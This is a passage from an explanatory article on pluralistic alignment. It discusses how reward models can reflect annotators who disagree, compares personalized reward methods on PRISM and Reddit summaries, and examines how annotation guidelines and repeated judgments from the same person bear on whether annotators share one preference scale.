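In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models without trying to find out who belongs to which group. They weight the models, aiming to match the vote shares on every pair. In the example with A, B and C, a model that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and one that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.4 would reproduce all three vote shares exactly, which no single score can do. A chatbot could then offer several answers, let the user choose a perspective, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

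On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single model that always sides with one answer. Such a model is easy to beat. On a vote of 75% to 25%, a model that is certain of the majority answer has a squared error of 0.25², or about 0.06, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 75% and have no error on that pair. The result doesn't show that annotators use different criteria, because a single scale with some randomness might match many of the votes too.

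#### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who knows the groups could choose the answer that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible. If the majority cares little about A versus B, the lowest group score is 0 for A and 9 for B, so the developer would pick B. But comparisons don't determine the level of a group's scores. Adding 20 to all of the minority's scores would change none of its choices, but it would make the majority the worse-off group under either answer, and the developer would pick A. Shirali and colleagues exclude this rule for that reason. They argue for using the average score but acknowledge that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

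Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, minimize the largest regret instead. A group's regret is its score for its favorite answer minus its score for the chosen answer, so adding 20 to all of a group's scores doesn't change it. Multiplying a group's scores by ten multiplies its regret by ten, so the developer has to assume that a point means the same to each group. Such rules can also give a few careless or extreme annotators a lot of influence if the method treats them as a group.

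*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for results that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off, which avoids comparing the groups' scores. In the example, this rules out C, since everyone prefers B to C, but it doesn't choose between A and B.

### What the gains over a single score show

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several personalized methods with one Bradley–Terry model for everyone. They used PRISM, which has 1,287 people with about six conversations each, and a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts by 40 annotators. For the Reddit results below, they trained the models on half the annotators, with 150 comparisons each, then adapted them to the other half with 50 comparisons each. The table shows how often each method picked the answer a person preferred.

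| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Past choices as input | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| Description inferred from past choices | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Mixture of typical users | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| Written description of the user | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Separately learned weights on shared scores | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| Cai and colleagues' method, older base model | 64.9% | 69.3% |
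| Cai and colleagues' method, newer base model | 65.3% | 69.7% |

Cai and colleagues' method models each person's reward as a weighted sum of two basic scores. Everyone starts from the same weights, which are trained so that a few examples are enough to adjust them. The method's best results are 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points above the shared model, but part of that gain comes from a newer base model. With the older one, which most of the other methods also used, the gains are 0.5 and 1.2 points.

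Strictness cannot explain these gains, but lasting differences in criteria could, as could differences in harm limits or ideal length. Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with individuals. With only one basic score, a positive personal weight changes the scale but gives everyone the same ranking. Cai and colleagues found that adding a second basic score helped only slightly, so their training procedure may account for much of the difference from the shared model.

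Small gains are not strong evidence for a shared scale either. As in PRISM-X, the researchers had little data on each PRISM participant, and the answers may have been too similar to reveal different criteria. More data per person may help. Compared with the shared model, most of the personalized methods did better on the Reddit summaries than on PRISM.

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the tenth of users for whom each method was least accurate. On PRISM, the other methods did worse than guessing for these users, and Cai and colleagues' method reached about 38%. Chance produces a similar result, so this low accuracy doesn't by itself show that some people have unusual criteria. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and had a dozen independent test pairs per person, its accuracy for the unluckiest tenth would be about 40%.

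Other benchmarks concentrate on cases where personal differences matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's requirements with one that violates them. The best existing reward model chose correctly 75.9% of the time. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only users with at least five comparisons. It also kept only prompts that a language model considered suitable for personalization and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. This left only 131 of the 13,383 users from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Because these benchmarks select such cases, they are useful for comparing personalized methods but can't show how often an ordinary reward model fails because people use different criteria.

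### Two wrong diagnoses

#### Mistaking criteria for cut-offs

Suppose ten annotators label six replies as condescending or not. Three replies mock the user, and the other three explain things the user obviously knows. Seven annotators flag only the mocking replies, and three flag only the ones that overexplain. Everyone flags three replies, so they all look equally strict, and correcting for strictness changes nothing.

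If replies are put on a single scale by the share of annotators who called them condescending, the mocking replies get 0.7 and the overexplained ones 0.3, as if overexplaining were a mild form of mockery. A majority vote labels the overexplained replies not condescending. The three annotators who flagged those replies disagree with the majority on every reply, so a routine quality check might remove these annotators. The other seven would then agree perfectly, and the developer might take this as proof that the labels had improved. The finished chatbot would avoid mocking people but might still explain things they already know.

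In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) distinguish between eliminating a minority view, as a majority vote does, and weakening it, as an average does. They argue that either can make a system less accurate as well as less fair, because the minority may know something the majority doesn't. Their examples include models that wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic. They don't think every disagreement is worth preserving, so developers still have to judge which ones are relevant.

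#### Mistaking cut-offs for criteria

The combined labels of the five annotators who share a scale of harm ranked every output correctly. A developer who trained one model on the three who flag many outputs and another on the two who flag few would have to train an extra model and would lose part of this ranking. The three stricter annotators all flag outputs 3, 4 and 5, so their labels can't be used to tell which of these is worst. Neither of the two more lenient annotators flags outputs 1, 2 or 3, so their labels can't be used to put those in order.

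The invented groups could also affect users. The developer might conclude that the lenient group likes more harmful answers, when its members only tolerate them. A chatbot personalized for that group might then give its users answers they consider worse.

This second mistake is easier to discover later if the developer kept the individual labels. If two groups' models rank new answers in nearly the same order, the developer can merge them. If a filter has removed the minority's labels or the dataset contains only majority votes, nobody can recover the minority's view from the data.

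### Why one judgment per pair is often not enough

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs in which one answer is informative and the other is warm. A different person judges each pair, and the informative answer wins 60% of the time. Like an even split, this result doesn't show whether each person's choices vary or people have fixed preferences that differ. Collecting more pairs judged this way would not help.

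Several judgments from each person would help, even if nobody else judged the same pairs. If everyone chooses information with probability 0.6, only about 16% of people will make the same kind of choice four times in a row (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), whereas everyone will if people have fixed preferences. This is why researchers can train personalized models on PRISM, where no two participants rated the same item. But the developer has to know which quality connects the pairs, or have enough data for a model to find it. Otherwise, the developer can learn little about a person's criteria from four choices between unrelated answers.

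Many anonymous judgments of the same pair don't solve the problem either. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) illustrates this with rankings of four items. Suppose half of one population ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and the other half *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*. In a second population, half rank them *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* and half *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*. Both populations produce the same votes on any two items, and even the same rankings of any three. They differ only in whether people who prefer *a* to *b* also prefer *c* to *d*, which a developer can learn only by asking the same person about both pairs. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit, so they try to match the votes without claiming to recover the real groups.

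Chidambaram and colleagues prove that when each person supplies limited data, comparisons of two answers cannot identify people's hidden preferences, but rankings of three or more can. The four-item example shows that rankings of three are not enough for every population, so the proof's guarantee probably depends on assumptions about how preferences are structured. Still, ranking three answers gives a developer more information about a person than a single comparison does, and takes only a little more work.

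### Written guidelines

Developers can also try to reduce disagreement before they collect labels. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. Prescriptive guidelines define a quality in detail for everyone to apply, while descriptive guidelines leave the meaning open so that the labels show what different people think. For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, OpenAI gave annotators a video and detailed instructions to make their comparisons consistent. Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

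When annotators share a scale, prescriptive guidelines can bring their cut-offs together. The developer can show annotators an output just above the intended cut-off and ask them to flag anything at least as harmful. In the example with five outputs, everyone might then flag 3, 4 and 5. These labels would match the developer's policy, but they would no longer show that output 5 is worse than output 3, because that information came from differences in annotators' cut-offs. A developer who wants both a consistent cut-off and a ranking should also ask for ratings or comparisons.

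When annotators use different criteria, prescriptive guidelines impose one of them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues quote DeepMind's instructions for GopherCite, a question-answering system: "answers which make you read less are better". Annotators who followed that rule would probably agree on the shorter necklace answer. Some users would still want a list of factors, but the labels would no longer reflect their view. Imposing one criterion may be right when a developer has to enforce a safety policy or when one group is wrong about the facts. But the resulting agreement measures how well annotators followed the instructions and doesn't show whether people share a scale.

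Guidelines don't remove all disagreement. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues mention a Baidu chatbot whose annotators agreed poorly even though they had precise definitions of qualities such as coherence and safety. OpenAI's annotators for the Reddit summaries also had detailed instructions, and in Halpern and colleagues' data, an average of 84% of them sided with the majority, compared with 63% of annotators in MultiPref. But judging summaries is a narrower task than judging chatbot answers in general, so the guidelines may not be the main reason for the difference.

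A developer could also use guidelines to test which account is right. The guidelines would show annotators one reference output and ask them to flag anything more harmful, without explaining what makes an output harmful. If annotators share a scale, they should then disagree mostly because of close calls and mistakes. If they use different criteria, they will still disagree about which outputs are more harmful than the reference.
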